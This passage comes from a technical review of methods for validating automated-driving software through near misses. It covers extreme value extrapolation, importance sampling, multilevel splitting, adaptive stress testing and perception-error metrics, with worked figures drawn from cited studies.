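| b | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
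| e | 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

The separate fits fell within the interval at all five junctions and the pooled fits at three. Estimates from counting simulated crashes directly fell outside it at all five. The estimate of 47,304 crashes a year comes from 27 collisions in five simulated hours, and the estimate of 1,752 from one collision in the same time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain many near misses but hardly any crashes, so the network had few examples from which to learn how people come to collide. If they are right, a developer may get a better estimate by extrapolating from simulated near misses than by counting simulated collisions.

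The score of five out of five is weaker evidence than it appears, because the police recorded only 17 crashes at the five junctions in three years, which makes the intervals very wide. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five, with about the same typical error as the separate fits. However, that guess requires some knowledge of local crash rates, which the extrapolation did not use. The separate fits also gave the highest prediction to the junction with the most crashes and the lowest to the two with the fewest, which a constant guess could not do. The method therefore looks promising for ranking junctions, but five sites are too few to establish how accurate its absolute crash rates are.

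The scaling to a full year is also rough. Liu and colleagues simulated the morning peak and scaled the result to all 8,760 hours of the year, which assumes that traffic is always that heavy. The police records used for comparison miss some minor crashes, so the two errors may partly cancel out. Their formula for the annual figure also has no term for the number of near misses, m, so readers cannot reproduce the predictions from the published parameters.

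The missing term makes no difference at junction c, where R is zero. The pooled fit there has a threshold of −1.50, a scale of 0.42 and a shape of −0.33. The curve therefore ends 0.42/0.33 = 1.27 seconds beyond the threshold, at a TTC of about 0.23 seconds. According to this model, no encounter there can have a lower TTC, yet the police recorded two crashes at the junction in three years. The simulation also produced one collision there during the same five hours.

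The other pooled fits are nearly as fragile. At junctions a, b and e, the curve ends about a tenth of a second or less beyond contact. If the shape parameter at junction a had been −0.37 instead of −0.34, with the same scale, the curve would have ended before contact and the prediction, which was successful, would have been zero.

The separate fits scored better than the pooled ones, although each had only a fifth of the data. Some of this advantage may come from noise rather than from better information about crashes. At junction c, the shape parameter varied between −0.42 and −0.04 from one repeat to another. A repeat whose curve stops short of contact adds zero to the average, the lowest possible value, while a repeat with a longer tail can add a lot. Random variation between fits therefore pushes the average up.

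### When the extrapolation fails

The theory assumes that near misses are independent and come from one distribution, but real samples often mix several kinds of encounter. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) notes that a time to collision of 3 seconds may be dangerous between cars travelling fast on a motorway but not between cars slowing down for an urban junction.

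When near misses have different causes, a curve fitted to all of them can underestimate crashes. Suppose a driving stack has 1,000 simulated near misses with a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds. In 990 of them, it followed another car closely and then braked in good time. If the tail of these events has a scale of 0.3 and a shape of −0.25, it ends at a TTC of 0.3 seconds, so they never lead to a crash. In the other ten, the stack detected a pedestrian late, and one in ten such events ends in a collision. The true expectation is therefore one crash per 1,000 near misses. The fitted curve will predict far less than one because the 990 harmless events largely determine the fit.

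A stricter threshold would eventually leave mostly late detections, which the Pareto curve would describe well, but by then the analyst might have only a handful of events. Separating the causes beforehand is better when the analyst knows them. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) did something similar for drivers overtaking in a driving simulator, jointly modelling one measure of closeness to a head-on collision and another of closeness to a rear-end collision. However, the developer of a learned stack may not know in advance which causes to separate.

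A failure mode that leaves no near misses is a more serious problem. A stack might occasionally fail to detect a parked lorry and drive straight into it, at a rate of λ crashes per run. The total crash rate is then the extrapolated rate plus λ, and the near misses contain no information about λ. If n runs have passed without such a crash, the developer knows only that λ is probably below 3/n, the same bound that counting collisions gives. Extrapolation can lower the estimate for failures that also produce near misses, but it cannot bring the upper bound on the total below 3/n unless the developer has some other reason to rule out crashes without near misses.

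A shortage of extreme events is easier to fix in a simulator. In the earlier example, where R was about 1 in 1,000, a standard approximation for the error of the fit gives an uncertainty in R of a factor of about 50 in either direction with 100 near misses, and about 1.5 with 10,000. More simulated driving therefore greatly reduces random error, but it doesn't separate mixed causes, and it reveals a failure that comes without warning only when the collision happens.

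### What to extrapolate

The analyst also has to choose the measure. Daniel Åsljung, who worked on this question at Chalmers University of Technology and in the Swedish car industry, compared TTC with measures of how close a vehicle is to the point where it can no longer avoid a collision. His main example is the brake threat number (BTN), which divides the braking needed to avoid a collision by the braking available:

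BTN = DRAC / maximum braking.

At a BTN of 1, braking alone can only just prevent the collision. If the two cars in the first section's DRAC example can each brake at 6 m/s², their BTNs are 0.42 and 0.83, although their TTCs are equal.

The brake threat number (BTN) should extrapolate better than time to collision (TTC), because a BTN of 1 marks the limit of what braking can prevent at any closing speed. TTC reaches zero only at contact, after braking has stopped being enough, and its value at the braking limit depends on closing speed. For a car that can brake at 6 m/s², the last moment to start braking comes at a TTC of 0.83 seconds if the closing speed is 10 m/s, and at 1.67 seconds if it is 20 m/s. A driver who has not yet braked at a TTC of 1.2 seconds can therefore still avoid a crash by braking in the first case but not in the second.

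The evidence supports this. *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that a measure based on inevitable collision was more robust than one based on the collision itself. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) reports that the difference was especially clear in the estimated collision frequency, and that a larger field test gave very similar results.

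That field test covered 250,000 km. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared the collision frequency extrapolated from it with crash statistics for rear-end collisions and judged the estimate reasonable. However, they could fit the curve in two ways, and the fit that used only the few most extreme events implied that the drivers were much safer than average. Åsljung attributes this to their being trained test drivers. He may well be right, but he could judge the result only because he had crash statistics for human drivers. The developer of a new driving stack has no such statistics and would not know which fit to trust.

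People did all of this driving, although the titles refer to autonomous vehicles. Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018) confirm in *TRUST-ME*, the project's final report, that the drivers were human and that the work covered only rear-end collisions. They say researchers still had to find out whether the method applies to automated vehicles and how sensor errors affect it.

Åsljung later simulated automated driving, testing an adaptive cruise control function in scenarios where another car cuts in ahead. The usual BTN predicts the next few moments by assuming constant acceleration. Åsljung also calculated a version after the event, from what the vehicles actually did, and it registered only a quarter as many failures. The same driving could therefore meet a safety target with one version and miss it with the other. He recommends measures that show some threat in every type of situation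 that could lead to a failure, so that each cause can be detected before it produces a crash.

### Whose crash rate the model estimates

Several research groups have fitted extreme value models to sensor data from automated vehicles. Some of these models estimate the crash risk of the traffic around the vehicle and have little to do with how well the vehicle drives.

Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, used recordings from Waymo cars as moving sensors on six main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Their model estimates the risk at each road site from encounters between pairs of vehicles, and lets that risk vary with the vehicles' speed, acceleration and braking. It does not estimate how often Waymo's software crashes. The researchers treated each 20-second recording as one block and took its maximum. Blocks this short make the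 most of sparse data, but the block maxima approximation is least reliable for them, because the worst moment of an uneventful 20 seconds is hardly extreme.

In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) applied a similar model to 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, using data from Argoverse 2, another collection of automated-vehicle recordings. They included near misses with kerbs and medians, which most studies of this kind leave out although many severe crashes involve a vehicle leaving the road. They define "crash-occurrence risk" as the probability that TTC falls below a critical threshold, so it is the risk of a severe near miss, and turning it into a crash rate would take a further step.

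Other studies concern the automated system itself. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, fitted the tail of the distribution of brake threat numbers from Volvo cars in the field. From this they derived a mean time between failures, with confidence intervals, as evidence for deciding whether to deploy driver-assistance and automated systems. Morando, in *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, compared the estimated collision risk with and without ACC, so errors common to both estimates cancel out. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (2024) extrapolates how often systems that take over the braking or steering in an emergency behave hazardously, for example by intervening dangerously. This is closer to what a developer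 wants to know than the overall crash risk of a road.

Åsljung also proposes that, after release, a manufacturer keep fitting the tail to near misses from its whole fleet and withdraw a function if the extrapolated failure rate rises above the target. In a simulated field test, this monitoring stopped unsafe functions much sooner than waiting for actual failures did, which exposed road users to considerably less risk. It can give early warning only of faults that produce near misses.

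## The view that near misses should guide the search for failures

Hydén's conversion factors and extreme value theory both use near misses to estimate the expected number of crashes. Many researchers who validate driving software use near misses only to guide their search for collisions. If the car comes within a metre of a cyclist in one simulated run and stays ten metres away in another, they try more runs like the first until the car hits something, and they count only the collision as a failure.

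A near miss can guide the search if a small change in the conditions would turn it into a failure. Near misses don't have to occur in any fixed ratio to crashes for this to work. Once the search finds a collision, an engineer can replay it and see what the software did. If closeness to a collision misdirects the search, the result is wasted computing time or a failure that nobody finds.

### Making dangerous runs more common

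Ordinary simulation draws the conditions of each run, such as the speeds of the other cars, as often as they occur in real traffic. In importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous conditions more often and corrects for it afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in ordinary traffic and q(x) their probability in the test. Over n runs,

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that end in a collision.

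Suppose sudden cut-ins happen in 1 ordinary run in 1,000, and the tester makes them happen in half of all runs. Each collision after a cut-in has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 10,000 runs produce 50 such collisions, they count as 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 of a collision, which gives a rate of 1 collision in 100,000 runs. The same number of ordinary runs would probably have produced no collisions. The weighting gives the right rate on average as long as the test can still produce every set of conditions that leads to a collision.

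Testers rarely know beforehand which conditions to favour, but near misses can help identify them. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method. They ran a batch of simulations, selected the 1% with the lowest minimum TTC, shifted the sampling towards the conditions of those runs, and repeated the process. They tested a car controlled by a neural network on a simulated stretch of California motorway with five other cars. One version used an end-to-end network that worked from camera images and lidar.

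The method produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as random sampling did. It moved the other cars so that they boxed in the tested car, and sped up the cars behind it by 20%. It also produced many sideswipes, because O'Kelly and colleagues measured TTC from the centre of the tested car. The centre is nearer to the doors than to the bumpers, so a sideswipe ended with a lower TTC than a rear-end collision. They counted a run as a dangerous event if its TTC fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds, so measuring from the centre affected the count as well as the search.

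In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre. Such a network learns nothing from most moments of driving, because they contain no danger, so the researchers kept only the moments when a crash was possible within a short time, such as a second. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps never did. The researchers used closeness to a crash to select the training data, but only crashes affected the reward.

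On a simulated two-lane motorway, Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 runs to estimate the crash rate to a set precision, while ordinary simulation needed 190 million. Crashes occurred in about 3 of every 1,000 test runs but in only 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary ones, so each test crash was weighted on average as one twenty-thousandth of a crash. With the same weights applied, the distributions of TTC and PET among near misses agreed with those from ordinary simulation. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks, where 156 and 117 runs were enough, while ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million at each.

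The number of crashes a search causes can be a misleading measure of how good the search is. In one side experiment, they trained the network on traffic that it was itself controlling. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate.

The same group has since proposed a test for independent assessors in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The test combines importance sampling with fixed scenarios modelled on a human driving test. The group wants both because end-to-end systems may fail in routine driving as well as in rare situations. They cite a finding that more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous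 Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the test to an open-source system designed to drive without human supervision in set conditions.

All these rates depend on p(x), the assumed frequency of each set of conditions. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, object that the traffic data needed to estimate p(x) are expensive and often incomplete. Instead, they measure the share of all possible scenarios that is risky, which allows a comparison between vehicles but doesn't give a crash rate.

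### Reaching a collision in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. If T is the minimum TTC of a run and t₁ > t₂ > … are ever lower thresholds, then

P(collision) = P(T < t₁) × P(T < t₂, given T < t₁) × … × P(collision, given T < the last threshold).

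Suppose a tester runs 1,000 random simulations and 100 of them have a minimum TTC below 2 seconds. She discards the rest, copies the 100 until she has 1,000 again, and makes small random changes to the conditions of each copy. She accepts a change only if the new run's minimum TTC is also below 2 seconds, and she accepts changes towards rarer conditions less often, so that the set still represents the runs in ordinary traffic that fall below the threshold. Then she lowers the threshold and repeats the process.

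| Stage | Runs start from | Target | Share that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all traffic | TTC below 2.0 s | 10% |
| 2 | TTC below 2.0 s | TTC below 1.2 s | 10% |
| 3 | TTC below 1.2 s | TTC below 0.6 s | 10% |
| 4 | TTC below 0.6 s | TTC below 0.2 s | 10% |
| 5 | TTC below 0.2 s | collision | 20% |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or one collision in 50,000 runs. Its relative error is about 20% in the ideal case, where the runs within each stage are independent. Random simulation would need 1.25 million runs for the same precision, whereas the tester used little more than 5,000. Unlike extreme value theory, the method assumes no particular shape for the tail, because the last stage contains simulated collisions.

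Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied the method to Openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, which combines learned camera perception with a conventional planner. They varied the weather and the behaviour of five other cars on a simulated motorway. They set the failure threshold at a TTC of 0.1 seconds, so some extremely close misses counted as failures. About one run in 10,000 failed, or one every 1,250 miles. For events that rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten compared with the same number of random runs. For failure thresholds above 0.8 seconds, random sampling worked better.

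The failures fell into four groups, divided by weather (sun or rain) and relative speed (low or high). In one group, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner used that information poorly, and the vehicle accelerated into the car. Openpilot cars usually also have radar, which the simulator could not model, so some of these crashes might not happen on the road.

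### Training software to cause collisions

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The software being trained is an opponent that controls the surroundings of the tested vehicle, for example by moving a pedestrian or adding noise to what the vehicle perceives. Researchers first developed the technique for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. A typical reward has three parts:

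- at each step, a penalty that grows with how unlikely the opponent's action is;
- at the end of a run without a collision, a large fixed penalty plus a further one for the distance by which the vehicle missed;
- no final penalty if there is a collision.

The opponent should therefore learn to cause a collision by the most likely route. The distance penalty guides the search by penalising safe runs less the closer they come to a collision. Without it, every run that ends safely gets the same fixed penalty, and the step-by-step penalties favour ordinary behaviour, which a good driving system handles well. The search gives engineers a failure to study but doesn't estimate how often failures happen.

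Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, wanted a varied collection of failures. They used a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators use, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. Their procedure combines it with falling thresholds:

1. Draw sequences of disturbances, such as sensor errors, at random and simulate each one.
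2. Score each run by how close it came to failure, and set a threshold at, say, the closest half.
3. Train the diffusion model on the runs below the threshold, telling it the score of each.
4. Ask the model for new disturbances with scores between the threshold and outright failure, simulate them, and lower the threshold.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

### A commercial lorry planner

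Until recently, researchers had tried both techniques mainly on simple driving models. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied them to a commercial planner for self-driving lorries. Some of the team work at Torc Robotics, which develops such lorries and supported the study. The planner, which is not a learned system, chooses among candidate paths with a hierarchy of rules and then refines the chosen path by mathematical optimisation.

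In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the lorry. At every time step, the tester adds an error to that vehicle's position as the lorry perceives it. The errors follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows with distance and is 2 m along the road at 50 m. Warner and colleagues intended these errors as an upper limit, so a lorry whose sensors meet the specification should do at least as well. They did not measure the errors on a real sensor.

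| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, which by the 3/n rule shows only that the collision rate in this scenario, with this noise, is probably below 3/2,000, or 1 in 667. A simple car-following model, by contrast, collided in 40% of random runs. Including 1,000 training runs each, the two searches took 14 and 17 hours of simulation, compared with 26 hours for the 2,000 random runs.

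The 94.6% measures how well the opponent had learned to cause collisions and is not a failure rate. The last column of the table shows how improbable its methods were. If the logarithms are natural, the noise in a typical collision from adaptive stress testing was about 10⁶⁰⁰ times less probable than the noise in one from diffusion sampling, although runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable. The diffusion collisions came from noise about as probable as an ordinary random sequence. Such collisions can still be very rare, because only a tiny share of the equally probable sequences may end in one, and neither search estimated that share.

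Warner and colleagues also computed near-miss measures for the 300 diffusion runs. Nine runs ended in a collision, and ten others had a minimum TTC below 1.5 seconds. The ratio of roughly one near miss per collision is far lower than in Svensson's figures for human drivers, but it is weak evidence about the lorry, because the researchers had trained the sampler to bring the vehicles together.

In four of the nine collisions, DRAC rose above 7 m/s², the lorry's maximum deceleration, and the researchers class these collisions as unavoidable. They attribute the other five to the planner, since the lorry could still have braked in time. On average, TTC fell below its 1.5-second limit 2.24 seconds before contact, while DRAC passed its limit only 0.23 seconds before. The TTC warning came more than 1.5 seconds before contact because the vehicles did not keep closing at a constant speed. A DRAC limit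 set at the lorry's maximum deceleration inevitably gives a late warning, and a lower limit would have given more time.

The searches used the minimum distance between the vehicles, not TTC. Warner and colleagues report that 2,000 random runs produced no collision, but they do not report how many produced near misses, a number that matters to the dispute between the positions. If TTC had fallen below 1.5 seconds in dozens of those runs, counting near misses would have exposed the weakness without any search. If it had in none of them, a developer relying on that count would have seen no sign of a planner fault that 1,000 training runs could uncover.

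### Where there is no slope to follow

A search depends on how the score changes between runs with slightly different conditions, not on how TTC changes during a single run. Take a car that approaches a parked lorry at 20 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as it detects it. If low sun delays detection until the lorry is 60, 45 or 36 m away, the minimum TTC is 3.0, 2.0 or 0.9 seconds, and below about 33 m the car hits the lorry. A search can reduce the minimum TTC step by step by making the sun a little lower each time. Now suppose that the software detects the lorry at 60 m at every sun angle except one, where it never detects it. TTC still falls steadily to zero during the run at that angle, but every neighbouring run has a minimum of 3.0 seconds, so the scores from those runs can't guide the search towards the collision.

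In some simple driving systems, a failure cannot be isolated like this. Zhou and colleagues prove that in car-following, under specific settings, the set of safe scenarios is convex, meaning any blend of two safe scenarios is also safe, so no failure can lie between them. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large neural network that works from camera images, and Norden and colleagues remark that failure regions are often discontinuous in problems with many variables.

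An isolated failure also affects the estimate from multilevel splitting. If the earlier example included one with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the true collision rate would be 3 in 100,000. The first 1,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of including that failure. If the tester repeated the procedure 100 times, and the later changes never led to the failure, about 99 of the estimates would be near 2 in 100,000 and the other would be about 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues call the method unbiased in the sense that the average is correct, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get a figure that is too low.

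*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested whether a search could find collisions without a reward for bringing the car and pedestrian close together. A simulated car approached a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph while the search algorithm controlled the pedestrian and the car's sensor errors. Deep reinforcement learning found collisions quickly with the reward, but found none in 100 rounds of training without it. This fits the view that near misses help guide the search. However, the researchers also moved the pedestrian's starting point by 2 m for the test without the reward, so a collision required unlikely behaviour. Some of the difference may therefore come from the harder scenario.

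The lorry study doesn't settle how much the slope matters either, because Warner and colleagues did not try a weight of zero on distance. The collision rate stayed between 93% and 98% as they varied the weight from 100 to 5,000. The learning rate, an ordinary training setting that controls how fast the opponent changes, had a much larger effect. The opponent caused collisions in 96% of runs at a learning rate of 0.0003, but in only 3% at 0.001. Someone who had tried only 0.001 would have thought the planner far harder to break. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it has no equivalent of the 3/n rule.

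A search is also limited to what the tester lets it vary. The lorry's opponent could shift the perceived position of a vehicle but not remove the vehicle from the lorry's view, so it could not have found a case where the lorry failed to detect a vehicle at all. Feng's group varied the manoeuvres of other vehicles but not the weather. The lorry experiment also would not work on a network that goes directly from pixels to a path, because such a network has no object positions to disturb.

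### Many versions of the same crash

Even when near misses guide a search towards failures, it may keep finding the same kind. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, and often ones that no driver could have avoided. In the lorry study, the opponent's collisions followed a single broad pattern. The opponent also learned to shift the perceived vehicle pointlessly to the right before the leftward shift that caused the collision.

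Delecki and colleagues measured this narrowness on problems where they already had 1,000 failures from very long random simulations. Coverage is the share of those known failures that have a generated failure close by. For a simulated lunar lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures in 91% of its runs but covered only 3% of the known ones. Diffusion sampling produced failures in 67% of its runs and covered 88%. For the system that keeps an F-16 fighter from flying into the ground, adaptive stress testing covered 0.2% and diffusion sampling covered 98%. The cross-entropy method can also sample failures unevenly. In one driving scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it drew far too many examples of a rare kind of failure and too few of two others.

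One remedy is to change the reward. Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to it and found a larger and more varied set of failures. However, a purely numerical reward has limits because very different behaviour by the driving software can earn the same score, as *SPHINX* (2026) points out.

Another remedy is to start the search from many points. Go-Explore, which Koren and Kochenderfer borrowed from research on video games, stores points reached in earlier runs, returns to one of them, and explores from there. It found collisions in both of the scenarios without a closeness reward, including a longer one where the other methods failed. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a search over the vehicles' starting positions as well as their behaviour. Adding the starting positions revealed about 22% more distinct groups of failures, and the full method found up to 70% more than the alternatives.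 For each system tested, roughly 200 failures fell into about 12 patterns, so a long list of crashes may come from only a few faults.

These remedies make a search broader, but they cannot show that it has found every failure. Delecki's team could calculate coverage only by comparing their results with brute-force simulation, which took two billion runs for the lander. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a car company to rate 12 problems in testing automated driving. The problem of how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete tied for first place. The researchers then searched for studies on the two top problems and selected 17, of which 16 were about generating critical scenarios and only one addressed completeness.

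The score that guides a search can measure something other than closeness. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) scores runs by how badly a car breaks a formally stated traffic rule. Norden and colleagues suggest scoring the perception software's mistakes, such as how often it confuses one kind of object with another. If the parked lorry becomes gradually harder to recognise as the sun sinks, that score would get worse before any run had a low TTC, which would again give the search a gradient to follow.

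## The view that warning signs must be sought inside the driving system

Measures of motion such as TTC can miss errors in a car's software. If the software loses track of the vehicle ahead for two seconds while that vehicle is pulling away, the gap widens, TTC is infinite and the drive looks normal. If the vehicle ahead has stopped, the same error may cause a collision, and a motion measure can register the danger, though perhaps too late to be of use. A motion measure may also give no warning, because software that fails to recognise an object can go on failing until impact.

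Researchers who hold the fourth position therefore want developers to count the errors directly. Hydén's observers could not tell what a driver had noticed, so they had to judge drivers by their movements. But the developer of a modular stack can read its list of detected objects at every step and, in a simulator, compare that list with the ground truth.

### Errors multiplied by situations

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, put this argument into a formula. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. The researchers, from Intel and Mobileye, assume that a collision needs a perception error and a dangerous situation at the same moment, and that the two occur independently. Then

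collision rate = error rate × share of driving time spent in dangerous situations.

They apply the formula separately to errors that make a scene look safer than it is, such as a missed vehicle, and to errors that make it look more dangerous, such as a phantom object that causes hard braking in front of a vehicle following closely. They leave out planning errors, arguing that formal safe-distance rules can keep a planner safe as long as perception is correct.

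Oboril and colleagues analysed the case of missed vehicles on German motorways, using 150 hours of traffic filmed by drones. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or if the time to collision with it was below 5 seconds.

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
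| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

About one miss in five would therefore happen in a dangerous situation. Human drivers on these motorways have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once every 130,000 hours. To match them, the software could make a severe miss (one capable of causing such an accident) at most once every 26,000 hours or so (0.199 × 130,000).

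The formula can also convert a measured rate of misses into a collision rate. Oboril and colleagues ran an academic lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recorded driving and found severe misses in 17 frames, or 12.1 per hour. Multiplying by 0.199 gives 2.4 severe collisions per hour, one every 25 minutes. But the 17 frames came from only three separate misses. If each miss counts once, the interval rises to about 2 hours 20 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that their model does not account for how long an error lasts. They chose the detector only for illustration, and a commercial car with several kinds of sensor should do far better.

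The formula is useful because it estimates the rate of a rare event from two more common ones. Suppose the software fails to detect a vehicle once in 100 hours and spends 1% of its time in dangerous situations. It should then collide once in 10,000 hours. A simulation of that length would contain about one collision, too few to estimate the collision rate well, but about 100 detection failures, enough to estimate their rate to within about 10%. The developer can measure the share of time spent in dangerous situations from ordinary traffic, without crash records. The formula could even cover failures that produce no near misses, such as driving into an undetected parked lorry, if the developer has measured how often the software fails to detect parked lorries in particular.

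The formula's main weakness is its assumption that misses and dangerous situations occur independently. If heavy spray covers 10% of driving time but accounts for half of the misses and half of the dangerous situations, the true collision rate is 2.8 times the one the formula gives, or one in 3,600 hours. Spray, darkness and low sun plausibly both worsen perception and make traffic more dangerous, so the formula will often underestimate the rate. The share of dangerous situations also comes from human driving and would differ for an automated car that keeps longer gaps. The model still depends on near-miss measures, since TTC largely determines which situations count as dangerous.

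Some of the same researchers have since added the planner to their analysis. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at a junction, whether it is going fast, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The car may overlook a hazard, detect it late, or detect it and respond badly. With faultless planning and a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking each hazard, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. With faultless perception and a planner that failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour during hazards, the probability was 1.2%.

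Popov and colleagues conclude that safety depends most on the planner, which the 2022 model leaves out. But their assumptions favour that result, because in the runs with imperfect perception the car always detected an overlooked hazard eventually and could not crash before detecting it. They also say that some of the model's parameters, such as the rate at which hazards turn into accidents, may be impossible to measure accurately.

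### Weighting an error by the braking it would demand

A raw count treats every missed vehicle alike, whether it is parked 50 m away in another lane or stopped directly ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, weight each error by the braking it would call for. Let v be the closing speed, R the distance to the object and t the car's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The braking needed is

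a = v² / (2(R − v × t)),

which is DRAC with the gap shortened by the distance the car closes before it reacts.

For a phantom object, the False Speed Reduction is the average braking demand multiplied by the time the phantom lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. For a missed object, the Maximum Deceleration Rate is the highest braking demand during the miss, adjusted for the object's own acceleration. If a car closes at 15 m/s on a stopped vehicle, the miss scores 3.2 m/s² if the car detects the vehicle at 40 m and 5.5 m/s² if it detects it only at 25 m. Kaul and colleagues class misses of 4 m/s² or more as critical.

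They applied the metrics to three perception systems on two public datasets of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. These are the results for cars in nuScenes.

| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Total False Speed Reduction (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

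CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT but would have caused a third less needless braking, because its phantoms were less persistent. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, had by far the fewest phantoms but the most critical misses. A single accuracy score would hide that difference. Part of the difference may come from using the same confidence threshold for all three systems, although their confidence scores are not equivalent.

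The metrics can also capture long gaps in detection that end harmlessly. In one Argoverse 2 recording, BEVFusion failed to detect a vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds. The miss scored only 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles slowed to a stop. The recorded car did not depend on BEVFusion, so the recording cannot show what would have happened if it had.

Of 3,237 missed objects that required braking at more than 3 m/s², 42% never had a TTC below 2 seconds. Many of these objects were probably no danger, so this figure is not strong evidence that TTC overlooks dangerous errors. The filter for possible collisions ignores lanes, so it admits oncoming traffic on the far side of the road. About 90% of the critically missed cars in nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 m. With a stricter filter, only 2% of missed objects remained, and the Maximum Deceleration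 Rate's ranking of them agreed much more closely with DRAC's (the rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.68). Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying safety. The metrics need ground truth, which is available in a simulator but not to a car on the road.

### Why unfamiliar situations may dominate the risk

Counting the kinds of error that testers have thought of helps only if those kinds cause most of the danger. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that they do not. He made this case in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) and developed it in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. The world contains a huge number of situations that are each very rare but together common enough to matter, which statisticians call a heavy tail. He compares the problem to learning about a lottery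 from a million tickets, which will probably not include a million-dollar winner.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of surprise, and a car encounters each kind once in 100 million miles. It would then encounter a surprise of some kind once every 10,000 miles. A developer who drives a million miles will encounter about 100 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. If the developer fixes every one, about 9,900 kinds remain and the rate of surprises falls by 1%. For this reason, Koopman doubts that developers can reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing.

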